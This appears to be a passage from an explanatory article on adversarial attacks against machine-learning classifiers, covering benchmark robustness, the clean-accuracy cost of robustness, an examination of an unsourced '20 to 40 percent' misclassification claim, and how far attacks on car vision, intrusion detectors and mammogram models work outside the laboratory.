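The two largest networks are the most accurate with and without an attack. Size may not be the only cause, because ResNet-101's training was also shorter and simpler. AutoAttack finds adversarial examples that 100 steps of projected gradient descent miss, but they lower accuracy by only another 1.6 to 4.3 points. On networks whose gradients are not misleading, a long gradient attack is nearly as effective as the full AutoAttack suite.

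With 1,000 images, chance can move a score near 60% up or down by about three points. On RobustBench's 5,000 images, the same ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L score 58.5% and 59.6% under AutoAttack, which is 1.6 and 2.7 points lower than on 1,000 images. A difference of a point or two between different papers' results therefore means little.

Reznik and colleagues also tested whether robust networks classify images as people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two of the four networks would give it different labels with high confidence. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each network matched an individual's choice about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%).

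The average had to be close to half, because the two networks disagree about every picture and only one of them can match a given answer. Seventeen other robust networks that had no part in making the pictures give a more informative comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. High robust accuracy shows that small pixel changes to ordinary photographs rarely change the label, but the network may still disagree with people on unusual pictures.

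### What robustness costs on clean images

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy but not how well an ordinary network would have done. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The gap is the robust network's clean accuracy minus the ordinary network's, in percentage points.

| Test | Robust networks | Their mean clean accuracy | Mean gap, same architecture | Mean gap, best ordinary network |
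|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −7.9 | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −4.0 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −14.0 | −29.5 |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −8.5 | −17.9 |

The same-architecture column better measures how much accuracy networks lose through adversarial training, because the best ordinary networks also have better designs. However, Bunzel found ordinary scores with exactly the same architecture for only 41 of the first 98 networks and ten of the 38 on CIFAR-100. Those scores also come from different papers with different training methods.

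The averages include networks from as far back as 2018, and newer ones lose less accuracy on clean images. Robust ImageNet networks from 2019 averaged 62.56% on these images, compared with 77.35% for those from 2024. But the ten most robust networks on each test still trailed the best ordinary network in clean accuracy, by an average of 5.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 13.1 on ImageNet and 21.2 on CIFAR-100.

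According to a theoretical analysis that Bunzel cites, some of this loss is unavoidable. The example with the texture weights follows similar reasoning. If a fragile pattern helps to tell cats from dogs, a network that ignores it must do worse on clean photographs. But several results suggest that much of the loss seen so far came from too little data or from how the networks were built.

MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, scores 83.08% on clean CIFAR-100 images and 41.80% under attack on RobustBench. Compared with the leader, it gains almost eight points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy. The vision transformer of Wu and colleagues reaches 95.76% on clean CIFAR-10 images, one point above the ordinary WideResNet on RobustBench, though the best ordinary network reaches 99.5%.

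Wu and colleagues also varied the setting that controls how strongly training favours stable answers over correct ones. Raising it from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07% without meaningfully improving robust accuracy, which stayed between 70.7% and 71.3%.

Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on unattacked images that differ from the training photographs. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network labelled 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained networks labelled 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case, but adversarial training improves average accuracy on CIFAR-10 across many kinds of damage, such as blur and noise.

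Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Let $a_0$ be the ordinary network's clean accuracy, and assume that it fails on every attack. Let $a_1$ and $r$ be the robust network's clean and robust accuracy. If a share $q$ of all inputs are attacks, the ordinary network gets $(1-q)a_0$ right and the robust one gets $(1-q)a_1 + qr$. The two are equal when

$$q = \frac{a_0 - a_1}{a_0 - a_1 + r}$$

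On CIFAR-10, the most robust WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench has 92.16% clean and 67.73% robust accuracy, compared with 94.78% and 0% for the ordinary version. The robust model classifies more inputs correctly overall when more than about 4% of them are attacks. On ImageNet, a robust ResNet-50 from 2020 has 64.02% clean and 34.96% robust accuracy, compared with 76.52% and 0% for the ordinary version, so it does better overall only when more than about 26% of inputs are attacks.

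Few operators would expect a quarter of inputs to be attacks. But the calculation counts all errors equally. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the ImageNet threshold falls to about 3%.

### Why the losses differ so much

The table shows the main results. Scores are percentages of the test images, and losses are calculated from unrounded figures. All but the first two networks had adversarial training.

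| Network | Test | Budget | Clean | Under attack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 94.8 | 0.0 | 94.8 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 4/255 | 76.5 | 0.0 | 76.5 |
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.1 | 44.0 | 43.1 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.7 | 73.7 | 20.0 |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 95.8 | 75.0 | 20.8 |
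| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$ 0.5 | 97.0 | 86.1 | 10.9 |
| RobustBench leader | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.2 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 38.4 |
| RobustBench leader | ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.6 | 59.7 | 18.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | ImageNet | 4/255 | 83.9 | 71.0 | 12.9 |

Training affects the accuracy loss most, but among networks with adversarial training, the attack budget also matters a great deal. Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks lose 20.8 points when attacks can change each value by up to 8/255, but only 10.9 at a Euclidean budget of 0.5. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 amounts to a Euclidean change of 1.7, more than three times that budget. The ImageNet losses aren't directly comparable with those on CIFAR-10 because the ImageNet attacks are allowed to change each value by only half as much.

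A network trained against one kind of change may be weak against another, so a robust accuracy holds only for the kind of change tested. Wang and colleagues trained their ImageNet network only against $L_\infty$ attacks. It kept 70.4% accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 2, but only 46.7% under an attack that limited the sum of all changes to 75. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes an earlier test of 16 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. When testers counted only the most damaging attack, the networks did worse than random guessing.

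A stronger attack can lower measured accuracy by a further ten points or more on the same network with the same perturbation budget. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that a defended CIFAR-10 network with 86.36% clean accuracy scores 60.44% under the fast gradient sign method and 48.10% under AutoAttack, both at 8/255. Testing with only the first attack would show a loss of 26 points instead of 38.

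AutoAttack itself can be too weak. Classifier B in the earlier comparison had 18.5% accuracy against the full suite. According to RobustBench, testers later reduced this to 7.4%, mainly by running the query-only random search from 30 starting points. Four other defences on the leaderboard, all published in 2019 or 2020, have robust accuracies below 1.5%.

The damage also depends on what the attacker knows, but attackers who know more don't always do more damage. In the same comparison, attacks that used the gradient did the most damage to classifier C, while the query-only attack did the most damage to classifier B.

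The number of points a network loses under attack is a poor way to rank networks, because a less accurate network has fewer points to lose. The accuracy of one entry on RobustBench falls from 44.73% to 32.64%, a loss of 12 points, compared with 20 for the leader. Yet that entry is much worse than the leader, since it mislabels more clean photographs than the leader mislabels attacked ones. On CIFAR-100, Wu and colleagues' network loses more points than the leader but is more accurate both with and without an attack.

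### Scans, malware and network traffic

Accuracy losses on photographs don't reliably predict losses on other kinds of data, partly because the same ε can mean something different. Many medical scanners record 4,096 levels of grey instead of 256. An ε of 8/255 then lets an attacker change each value by up to 128 levels, although a viewer may see no more difference than in an ordinary photograph.

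Medical classifiers often have two labels, such as "malignant" and "benign". Guessing would be right half the time if both were equally common, so an accuracy of 30% under attack is well below chance. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, the same accuracy would be 300 times better than guessing. A single accuracy figure also combines two errors with different consequences, since an attack may make the classifier miss a tumour or report one that isn't there.

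A file altered to fool a malware detector must still run. Changing every byte by a small amount would break the program, so experimenters usually limit attacks in other ways, for example by the number of bytes added. Accuracy losses measured this way can't be compared with those measured under limits on pixel changes.

Network intrusion detectors often work from summaries of traffic, whose values depend on each other. For example, ten packets with an average size of 100 bytes must total 1,000 bytes. An attack that raises only the average, by 3%, may fool the classifier, but no real traffic could have those values. Experiments that alter each value separately can therefore overstate the loss of accuracy, unless the experimenters check that real traffic could produce the altered values.

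## What does a reported rise of 20 to 40 percent in misclassification mean?

The claim that adversarial examples raise misclassification by 20 to 40 percent has no known primary source. Some test results fall in that range, but the benchmark losses in the previous section ran from 11 to 95 percentage points. Similar warnings circulate without a number. A typical one, in the security company Palo Alto Networks' explainer *What Is an Adversarial AI Attack?*, is that attacks can "silently degrade an AI model's accuracy over time".

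### Percent and percentage points

Even with a source, the claim would be ambiguous. If a classifier mislabels 5% of ordinary inputs, its error rate after a "20 to 40 percent" rise depends on what the percentage refers to.

| Meaning of "20 to 40 percent" | Error rate afterwards |
|---|---:|
| Error rises by 20–40% of its old value | 6–7% |
| Error rises by 20–40 percentage points | 25–45% |
| Accuracy falls by 20–40% of its old value | 24–43% |
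| The error rate under attack is 20–40% | 20–40% |

A relative rise of 40% adds two errors per hundred inputs, while a rise of 40 percentage points adds forty. An attack success rate is a third measure, and it may count only inputs that the classifier first labelled correctly. In that case, a rate of 20% to 40% gives the same result as the third row, provided the inputs the classifier already mislabelled stay wrong.

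### The VGG16 study

*Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Learning Models against Adversarial Attacks* (Luján-Mora and colleagues, 2024) seems to match the claim closely. The study tested VGG16, an older image classifier. Its abstract reports an average 25% decrease in accuracy under the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, and 35% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. That attack, introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, with no fixed limit on the size of the change.

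The body of the paper gives two conflicting sets of accuracies. It also gives counts of right and wrong answers for 400 images, which imply a third set. All figures are percentages.

| Source of the figure | No attack | Fast gradient sign | Projected gradient descent | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Main evaluation | 82 | 65 | 68 | 70 |
| Average of five runs | – | 65 | 50 | 40 |
| Counts of right and wrong answers | 91 | 75 | 80 | 80 |

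Measured from 82%, accuracy falls by an average of 17, 32 and 42 percentage points over the five runs. The mean of 17 and 32 is 24.5, so the 25% in the abstract is probably a loss in points, averaged over two attacks. The table doesn't yield 35% for the Carlini-Wagner attack, either in points or as a relative loss. That attack does the least damage in the main evaluation but the most in the five runs.

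It's also unclear which images the accuracies describe. Luján-Mora and colleagues list their data as handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, which each have ten classes, but their counts cover two classes called A and B, and their conclusion refers to photographs of dogs.

The attacks also had different perturbation budgets, 0.3 for the fast gradient sign method and 0.1 for projected gradient descent. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.3 lets each value change by 76 of 255 levels, almost ten times the usual 8. Projected gradient descent took 40 steps of size 0.001. In the standard version of the method, that changes a value by at most 0.04, so the attack could not have used its full budget. This may explain why projected gradient descent, normally the stronger method, did less damage in the main evaluation.

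The Carlini-Wagner attack noticeably distorted the colours of the example photograph. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should eventually fool an undefended classifier on nearly every image, so the remaining 40% or 70% accuracy probably reflects how the researchers ran the search more than any resistance in VGG16.

The study therefore confirms that VGG16 loses accuracy under attack, but its figures of 25% and 35% are too uncertain to support a general range.

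### Why a stronger attack gives a larger loss

A cleaner experiment shows how much the accuracy loss depends on the attack and its budget. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a small network that correctly labelled 98.63% of clean handwritten digits. They then attacked all 10,000 test digits with two methods at six budgets. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

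| Budget (ε) | Fast gradient sign | Projected gradient descent, 20 steps |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.02 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.05 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| 0.10 | 14.0 | 23.5 |
| 0.15 | 38.4 | 66.2 |
| 0.20 | 70.7 | 92.6 |
| 0.30 | 96.9 | 98.2 |

Only two of the twelve losses lie between 20 and 40 points. A tester could produce almost any loss from 1 to 98 points on this one network by choosing the budget.

At a budget of 0.15, the one-step attack lowers accuracy by 38 points and the repeated attack lowers it by 66. Both attacks use the same network, digits and budget, so the extra 28 points come from the repeated attack's better search, which recomputes the gradient at every step. Chance explains almost none of the difference, since accuracy varied by less than 0.2 points over five random starting points.

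The choice of attack matters most at intermediate perturbation budgets, where accuracy losses of 20 to 40 points occur. At the smallest budget, the two attacks reduce accuracy by nearly the same amount, because few digits lie close enough to a decision boundary for any attack to succeed. At the largest budget, both attacks cause the network to misclassify nearly every digit.

Defences also affect the figure. Hummel and colleagues rounded the attacked digits to 16 levels of grey, which raised accuracy at 0.15 from 32.5% to 46.6% and cut the loss from 66 points to 52.

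If a test is weak enough, it can show no loss of accuracy. Hummel and colleagues also trained a text-message spam filter to 98.75% accuracy, then made a few edits, such as swapping characters and adding spaces, to a small set of spam messages. The filter classified none of them as legitimate. But they chose the edits in advance rather than searching for ones that would fool the filter, so the result is little evidence of how it would perform against a determined spammer.

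The same problem misled researchers about defences. Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner defeated it with stronger attacks.

### The intrusion-detection study

Another result inside the range comes from *Extending XReason* (Jemaa, Rashid and Tahar, 2025), which studied a classifier that labels records of network traffic as normal or malicious. The classifier combines many decision trees and uses 18 values per record. It was trained on 20,655 records and tested on 8,853, and its accuracy was between 90% and 93%.

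XReason is a program that uses formal logic to find a minimal set of input values responsible for a prediction. Jemaa and colleagues used these sets to decide which values to alter, then counted how often the classifier changed its label.

| Label before the change | Records | Label changed | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious | 3,058 | 2,044 | 66.8% |
| Normal | 5,795 | 777 | 13.4% |
| All | 8,853 | 2,821 | 31.9% |

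The overall 31.9% is an average of two very different rates, weighted by how many records received each label. The same two rates would give 40.1% if the classifier had labelled half the records malicious, and 13.9% if it had labelled 1% malicious. Someone trying to hide an intrusion cares about the 66.8% rate. Making normal traffic look malicious instead wastes analysts' time on false alarms.

The table counts changed labels, which are not the same as new errors. Because there are only two labels, changing a wrong answer makes it right. Suppose the classifier was 90% accurate, so 885 of its 8,853 answers were originally wrong. If all 2,821 changed answers had been right, the error rate would rise by 31.9 percentage points. If 885 of them had been wrong, only the other 1,936 would become new errors, and the error rate would rise by 11.9 points. The published counts are consistent with any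 rise between those two figures.

The changes had an average Euclidean distance of 1.67 across 18 different traffic measurements, but it is hard to judge how small that is without knowing the measurements' scales. If real traffic could not produce the altered values, the reported rise in misclassification would overstate the danger.

Jemaa and colleagues built a detector from the same explanations. For each label, it stores which values usually matter and their usual range. It then compares the values responsible for a new prediction with what it stored. The suspicion score is the share of those values that don't fit. The detector caught 1,731 of the 2,821 altered records that had changed the label, or 61.4%.

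The 61.4% detection rate is reported without a false-positive rate, so we can't tell whether the detector is useful. A program that flagged 61.4% of all traffic at random would catch the same share of attacks.

### From attacked inputs to all traffic

These experiments measure how often a classifier fails on adversarial inputs. A deployed classifier receives both ordinary and adversarial inputs, so its overall error also depends on the proportion of each.

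Let $e$ be the error rate on ordinary inputs, $a$ the error rate on attacked inputs, and $q$ the attack share. Ordinary inputs make up $1-q$ of the traffic, so the overall error rate is

$$E = (1-q)\,e + q\,a$$

Subtracting $e$ gives the rise that the attacks cause:

$$E - e = q\,(a-e)$$

Suppose the classifier mislabels 5% of ordinary inputs and 95% of attacked ones. If a fraction $q$ of inputs is attacked, the overall error rate rises by $90q$ percentage points.

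| Attack share (q) | Overall error rate | Rise in points | Relative rise |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 5.09% | 0.09 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 0.9 | 18% |
| 2.2% | 7% | 2 | 40% |
| 22.2% | 25% | 20 | 400% |
| 44.4% | 45% | 40 | 800% |
| 100% | 95% | 90 | 1,800% |

If the reported rise means that overall error increased by 20 to 40 percentage points, between about a fifth and almost half of all inputs must be adversarial. If it means a relative increase of 20% to 40%, the required share is only a twentieth as large, about 1.1% to 2.2%.

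The possible rise is smaller for a more robust classifier. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench mislabels 6.3% of clean photographs and 26.3% of attacked ones. Even if every input were adversarial, its error rate would rise by only 20 points, so that attack could not cause a rise of 40 points.

The formula also limits when a claim of gradual decline in accuracy, like the one from Palo Alto Networks, can be true. Unlike poisoning, an adversarial example leaves the model unchanged, so accuracy falls over time only if attacks become more frequent or more successful, or if ordinary inputs become harder to classify.

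A small rise in errors over all traffic can still hide a serious problem. Suppose 0.1% of a million inputs are adversarial, and 950 of those 1,000 attacks (95%) succeed. Total errors rise only from 50,000 to 50,900, and an operator would need to check a very large sample to notice the difference. If each attack is a piece of malware, the average error rate is the wrong measure to monitor.

Operators rarely know $q$. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), a survey of attacks and their occurrence outside the laboratory, refers to "limited evidence" of real cases and argues that many of the threats don't justify the cost of robust models. The evidence may be limited because attacks are rare, but it may also be limited partly because people seldom notice them, so operators can't use it to estimate $q$.

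### Questions to ask of any such figure

- Which inputs does the percentage count? Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 400 of those. The attack has fooled it on 40% of all the images, or 50% of those it first got right. *VoteAlign* (2026), a study of a detector, states its choice clearly: its detection rates cover only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards.

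- Is the change relative or in percentage points, and what was the error rate before the attack? Without the earlier error rate, nobody can convert one into the other.

- What was the attacker trying to do, and with what access? A draft new edition of Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy, which NIST published in November 2026, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. An attack that needs a particular wrong label, for example, has a harder task than one that can use any wrong label.

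- How large was the change, and would anyone have noticed it? Redgrave and Czajka argue that small budgets pose the greater risk, because even untrained people can usually identify the cause of an error at 8/255. A large loss at a conspicuous budget may matter less than a smaller loss that leaves no visible trace.

- Do the errors fall mainly on one label? In the intrusion study, the overall rate was less than half the rate for records first labelled malicious.

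- What share of the inputs did the attacker alter? If the answer is all of them, the figure describes a test. To estimate the effect on live traffic, multiply the rise by a plausible attack share.

- Can a reader recompute the percentage from the published counts? For the VGG16 study, the counts give 91% accuracy before the attacks, while the text gives 82%.

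## How much of the damage carries over to systems in use?

Attacks usually do much less damage to systems in use than in benchmark tests, but a few work every time. In a benchmark test, the attacker controls the exact numbers the classifier receives. Outside the laboratory, a camera has to capture the altered object from an unpredictable distance and in unpredictable light. Software then processes the picture, and a model the attacker has never seen classifies it. Any of these steps can undo the attack. An attack that alters malware also fails if the malware no longer runs.

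### Printed photographs

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) reported the first printed-photo test in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. They printed clean and altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer and photographed the printouts with a handheld phone in normal indoor light. They then gave these pictures to Inception v3, the classifier they had designed the attacks against, using full knowledge of the model.

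The study compared the fast gradient sign method with two attacks that change the image in repeated small steps. One moves the image away from the correct label, and the other moves it towards the label that the classifier considers least likely. The table shows how many percentage points each attack lowered accuracy, compared with clean images that were also printed and photographed. The last column gives the share of successful attacks that stopped working after this process.

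| Attack | Budget | Points lost, digital file | Points lost, photographed printout | Attacks undone |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast gradient sign | 16/255 | 49.0 | 43.4 | 12.5% |
| Repeated steps | 16/255 | 53.0 | 23.9 | 40.4% |
| Repeated steps, least likely label | 16/255 | 78.4 | 11.1 | 72.2% |
| Fast gradient sign | 8/255 | 47.1 | 21.6 | 33.3% |
| Repeated steps | 8/255 | 47.0 | 21.5 | 52.1% |
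| Repeated steps, least likely label | 8/255 | 78.4 | 6.9 | 86.3% |

The attack that caused the most errors on the image files caused the fewest once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the attack's repeated steps, which produce fine pixel adjustments that a camera easily destroys. In separate tests, blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80–90% of the repeated-step attacks, while changes in brightness and contrast undid few attacks of any kind.

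Each row is based on about 100 images, so differences of a few points mean little. The camera pointed almost straight at the page, which made the test easier for the attacker. But Kurakin and colleagues did nothing to help their attacks work when photographed, and an attacker who did could do better.

### Distance, angle and light

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US policy research organisation, tested an attack on three object detectors by attaching printed patches to a Jeep and filming it from a drone. A patch is a conspicuous pattern that covers a small part of the scene, so the attack doesn't depend on tiny changes to every pixel. The researchers knew everything about the detectors and designed the patches to still work after printing and some changes of scale.

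The patches cut detection rates to almost zero on all three models when added digitally. On the real Jeep, they interfered with detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Zhang and colleagues estimated that fooling distant surveillance cameras would require patches at least the size of football fields.

Video adds another obstacle. Even if a patch worked on 99% of frames, the detector would find the vehicle in one frame out of 100, or about once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second. According to Zhang and colleagues, that is frequent enough to track it. But in practice these detections might cluster, which would leave longer gaps between them.

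Attackers can also use light. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys attacks on car vision. In one demonstration, sunlight reflected onto a 30 km/h sign made a classifier read it as 80. In another, flickering light produced stripes in the camera's image that people at the scene could not see. A third used patches that look harmless by day but take effect in a car's headlights at night.

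These attacks exploit the camera's behaviour instead of trying to work despite it. Gupta and Passerone conclude that attackers need only low to medium capability to target a car's inputs, because they need no access to the car's computers and can reuse cheap objects in many places. The evidence is research demonstrations, which show that such attacks are possible but not how often they happen or how reliably they work on cars people can buy.

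### Four commercial cars

The best evidence on commercial cars comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from leading US brands and reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to stop a system from detecting a sign. Because the cars' software is secret, they designed each attack on two public detection models and relied on it also working on the cars.

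They tested every combination of attack, public model, car and supported sign three times, driving towards the sign at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. Two of the 30 combinations hid the sign in all three runs, and the other 28 did not hide it in any. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models in the original papers.

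The published transfer rates did not predict which attacks would work. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, although it had previously fooled one unnamed commercial vehicle. The attack with the lowest rate, 18.9%, was one of the two that succeeded. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025) similarly concludes that common robustness measures are poor indicators of performance against real attacks.

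Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that a major reason for the low success rate is that the cars store the signs they detect. They displayed a sign to each car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. An attack that hides a sign from such a car must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once.

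If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding a sign at each of ten independent moments, its chance of hiding the sign at all ten is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. If the chance at each moment is only 50%, an attack hides a real sign throughout 0.1% of the time but makes a false one appear at least once 99.9% of the time. Real moments are not independent, because the sign and the light hardly change between them, but hiding a sign throughout is still harder than making a false one appear once. When Wang, Xie and colleagues took the system's memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from a published 50% to 90% or so to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

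Memory cannot be the whole explanation, as the results for each car show.

| Car and sign | Remembers signs? | Attack setups tested | Setups that hid the sign |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Car 1, stop | No | 6 | 0 |
| Car 2, stop | Yes | 6 | 2 |
| Car 2, speed limit | Yes | 6 | 0 |
| Car 3, speed limit | Yes | 6 | 0 |
| Car 4, speed limit | Yes | 6 | 0 |

Both successes were against a car with memory, and every attack failed against the one car without it. Poor transfer to the cars' unknown models probably contributed to the failures too. Three runs per setup are also too few to rule out chance, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight.

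Although the average was 6.7%, Car 2's stop-sign recognition failed every time under two of the six setups. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving. Commercial systems can therefore be vulnerable, but success against one is weak evidence that an attack will work against another.

### Several sensors

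Many self-driving systems combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A sticker that fools a camera has no effect on a radar, so Zhang and colleagues recommend combining sensors as a defence. The benefit depends on how the system settles disagreements between sensors. They cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, although no attack was involved. The car's software reclassified her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash and discarded her tracked path each time.

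An attacker may also target sensor fusion, the step that combines data from several sensors. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving perception, and only a handful tested attacks on several sensors together. Sixteen proposed sensor fusion as a defence without showing experimentally that it would stop the attack they studied. In their own simulation, Khan and colleagues combined false camera and lidar signals to create an object that wasn't there. Most of the 48 studies used recorded data or simulation, and fewer included physical tests, so there is little evidence for either the attacks or the defence.

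### Malware and network traffic that must still work

A malware author can change a file directly, with no camera in between. However, *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) explains that gradients can guide an attack on a malware classifier only if someone can build a real file with the altered values.

*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) describes further limits on network attackers. The classifier works from measurements of the traffic, which attackers can't edit directly. They can change only the packets, usually without knowing which measurements the classifier uses. The receiving computer discards packets with faulty headers, and changing a packet's contents may disable the attack it carries. Some measurements describe the victim's replies, which the attacker doesn't control. Intrusion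 detectors also don't report their decisions to outsiders, so an attacker can't easily learn by trial and error.

ElShehaby and Matrawy also tested attacks on a classifier that is retrained every day. They designed the attacks with full knowledge of one day's model, then used them against that model and against the versions retrained once and twice. The training data contained no adversarial examples. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of their nine tests.

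| Classifier and attack | No attack | Same day | One retraining | Two retrainings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neural network, fast gradient sign | 99.7 | 75.6 | 93.8 | 96.6 |
| Neural network, projected gradient descent | 99.7 | 75.0 | 94.6 | 92.9 |
| Convolutional network, projected gradient descent | 99.7 | 58.4 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| Linear classifier, projected gradient descent | 99.8 | 15.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

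Retraining made the attacker's knowledge out of date, but it should not make the new model more resistant to a fresh attack. A model can also have high accuracy and still miss intrusions. In the first row, the network recognised all malicious records before the attack, but after one retraining it still missed 12% of them.

The linear classifier's complete recovery is surprising because attacks often transfer between models trained on similar data. The experiment covered only three days of a 2018 dataset, so it needs repeating on other traffic. It also gave the attacker direct control of the classifier's inputs, which a real intruder would lack.

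elShehaby and Matrawy do not conclude that evasion is impossible. They consider small changes made without any knowledge of the model the most practical method, and they expect retraining to have little effect on it. However, such changes work inconsistently and can even make malicious traffic easier to detect.

### Altered mammograms

In medicine, a specialist may look at the same image as the classifier. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) tested whether that helps. The researchers used an image generator to add cancerous-looking tissue to healthy mammograms and remove it from mammograms with cancer.

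The diagnostic model had correctly classified 363 of 438 test images. It misclassified the altered versions of 251 of those 363, or 69.1%. These errors included 42 of the 44 images altered to remove signs of cancer and 209 of the 319 altered to add them.

Five breast-imaging radiologists then looked at a set of images, half real and half altered, and judged whether each was real. After studying 100 pairs of original and altered images, they repeated the task on new images. The "real images doubted" columns include the few real images that a radiologist was unsure about.

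| Years of experience | Altered images spotted | Real images doubted | Spotted after training | Doubted after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 | 29% | 6% | 30% | 15% |
| 13 | 51% | 35% | 65% | 51% |
| 12 | 35% | 0% | 51% | 3% |
| 7 | 71% | 6% | 70% | 5% |
| Under 1 | 44% | 39% | 27% | 35% |

The range of 29% to 71% is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rates. The least experienced reader spotted 44% of altered images but doubted 39% of real ones, which is little better than guessing. The reader with 12 years' experience spotted fewer altered images but doubted no real ones, and was the only reader training clearly helped. After training, the reader with 13 years' experience spotted more altered images but also doubted about half of the real ones.

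Unlike in the usual adversarial example, the generator changed the medical content of these images, so a model that answers "cancer" when tumour-like tissue has been added is labelling the picture correctly. A more accurate model might be fooled more often, and training it to ignore tiny pixel changes would not help. Zhou and colleagues suggest that radiologists may catch an attack with faint noise more easily, because the model's diagnosis would contradict what they can see. This safeguard works only if someone reviews the image. Both kinds of attack require access to the hospital's images.

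### Would a real attacker use these methods?

Apruzzese and colleagues stated the sceptical view in the title of a 2022 paper, "Real attackers don't compute gradients". According to elShehaby and Matrawy, Apruzzese's team worked with industry and could not identify a real attacker who had used gradients to design an attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion.

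Zhang and colleagues agree that attackers are more likely to use simpler methods. An intruder who can alter data inside a military network can also do more destructive things there. In one of their experiments, a program identified speakers from recordings with 82% accuracy. An adversarial attack lowered this to 70%, while added static lowered it to 56% and a slightly reduced sampling rate to 32%. The comparison favours the simple methods, though, because the adversarial attack was designed to fool a program that transcribes speech.

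Keeping a model secret gives it little protection once an attacker can deliver exact pixel changes. In another of their tests, a small image classifier's accuracy fell from 73% to 8% when the attacker knew everything about it, and to 18% when the attacker had neither its design nor its training data. The test was digital, so it doesn't show how much secrecy helps when an attacker can't control exact pixels.

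Attackers also don't need gradients to search for a weakness. They can use random search instead, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out in reply to sceptics. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) adds that having to get past a whole system makes a real attacker's task harder, though it helps that the changes don't have to be invisible.

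Much of the disagreement is therefore about methods. The makers of the crude phishing pages that Vassilev and colleagues describe needed no gradients, but they still deliberately altered an input to mislead a classifier. The sceptics are probably right that most attackers will use the easiest method that works. If so, benchmark losses under gradient attacks are a poor forecast of everyday damage, but this doesn't mean classifiers are safe from evasion. If operators block the crude methods, attackers may find more elaborate ones worth the effort.

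### What the incident record can show

Public lists of incidents mix crimes with demonstrations, so counting every entry would overstate the number of malicious attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* reviews alleged real-world cases, mainly from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE. In some of them, academics attacked a production system without malice. These cases confirm that the product was vulnerable, but they don't show who would attack it maliciously or why. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted.

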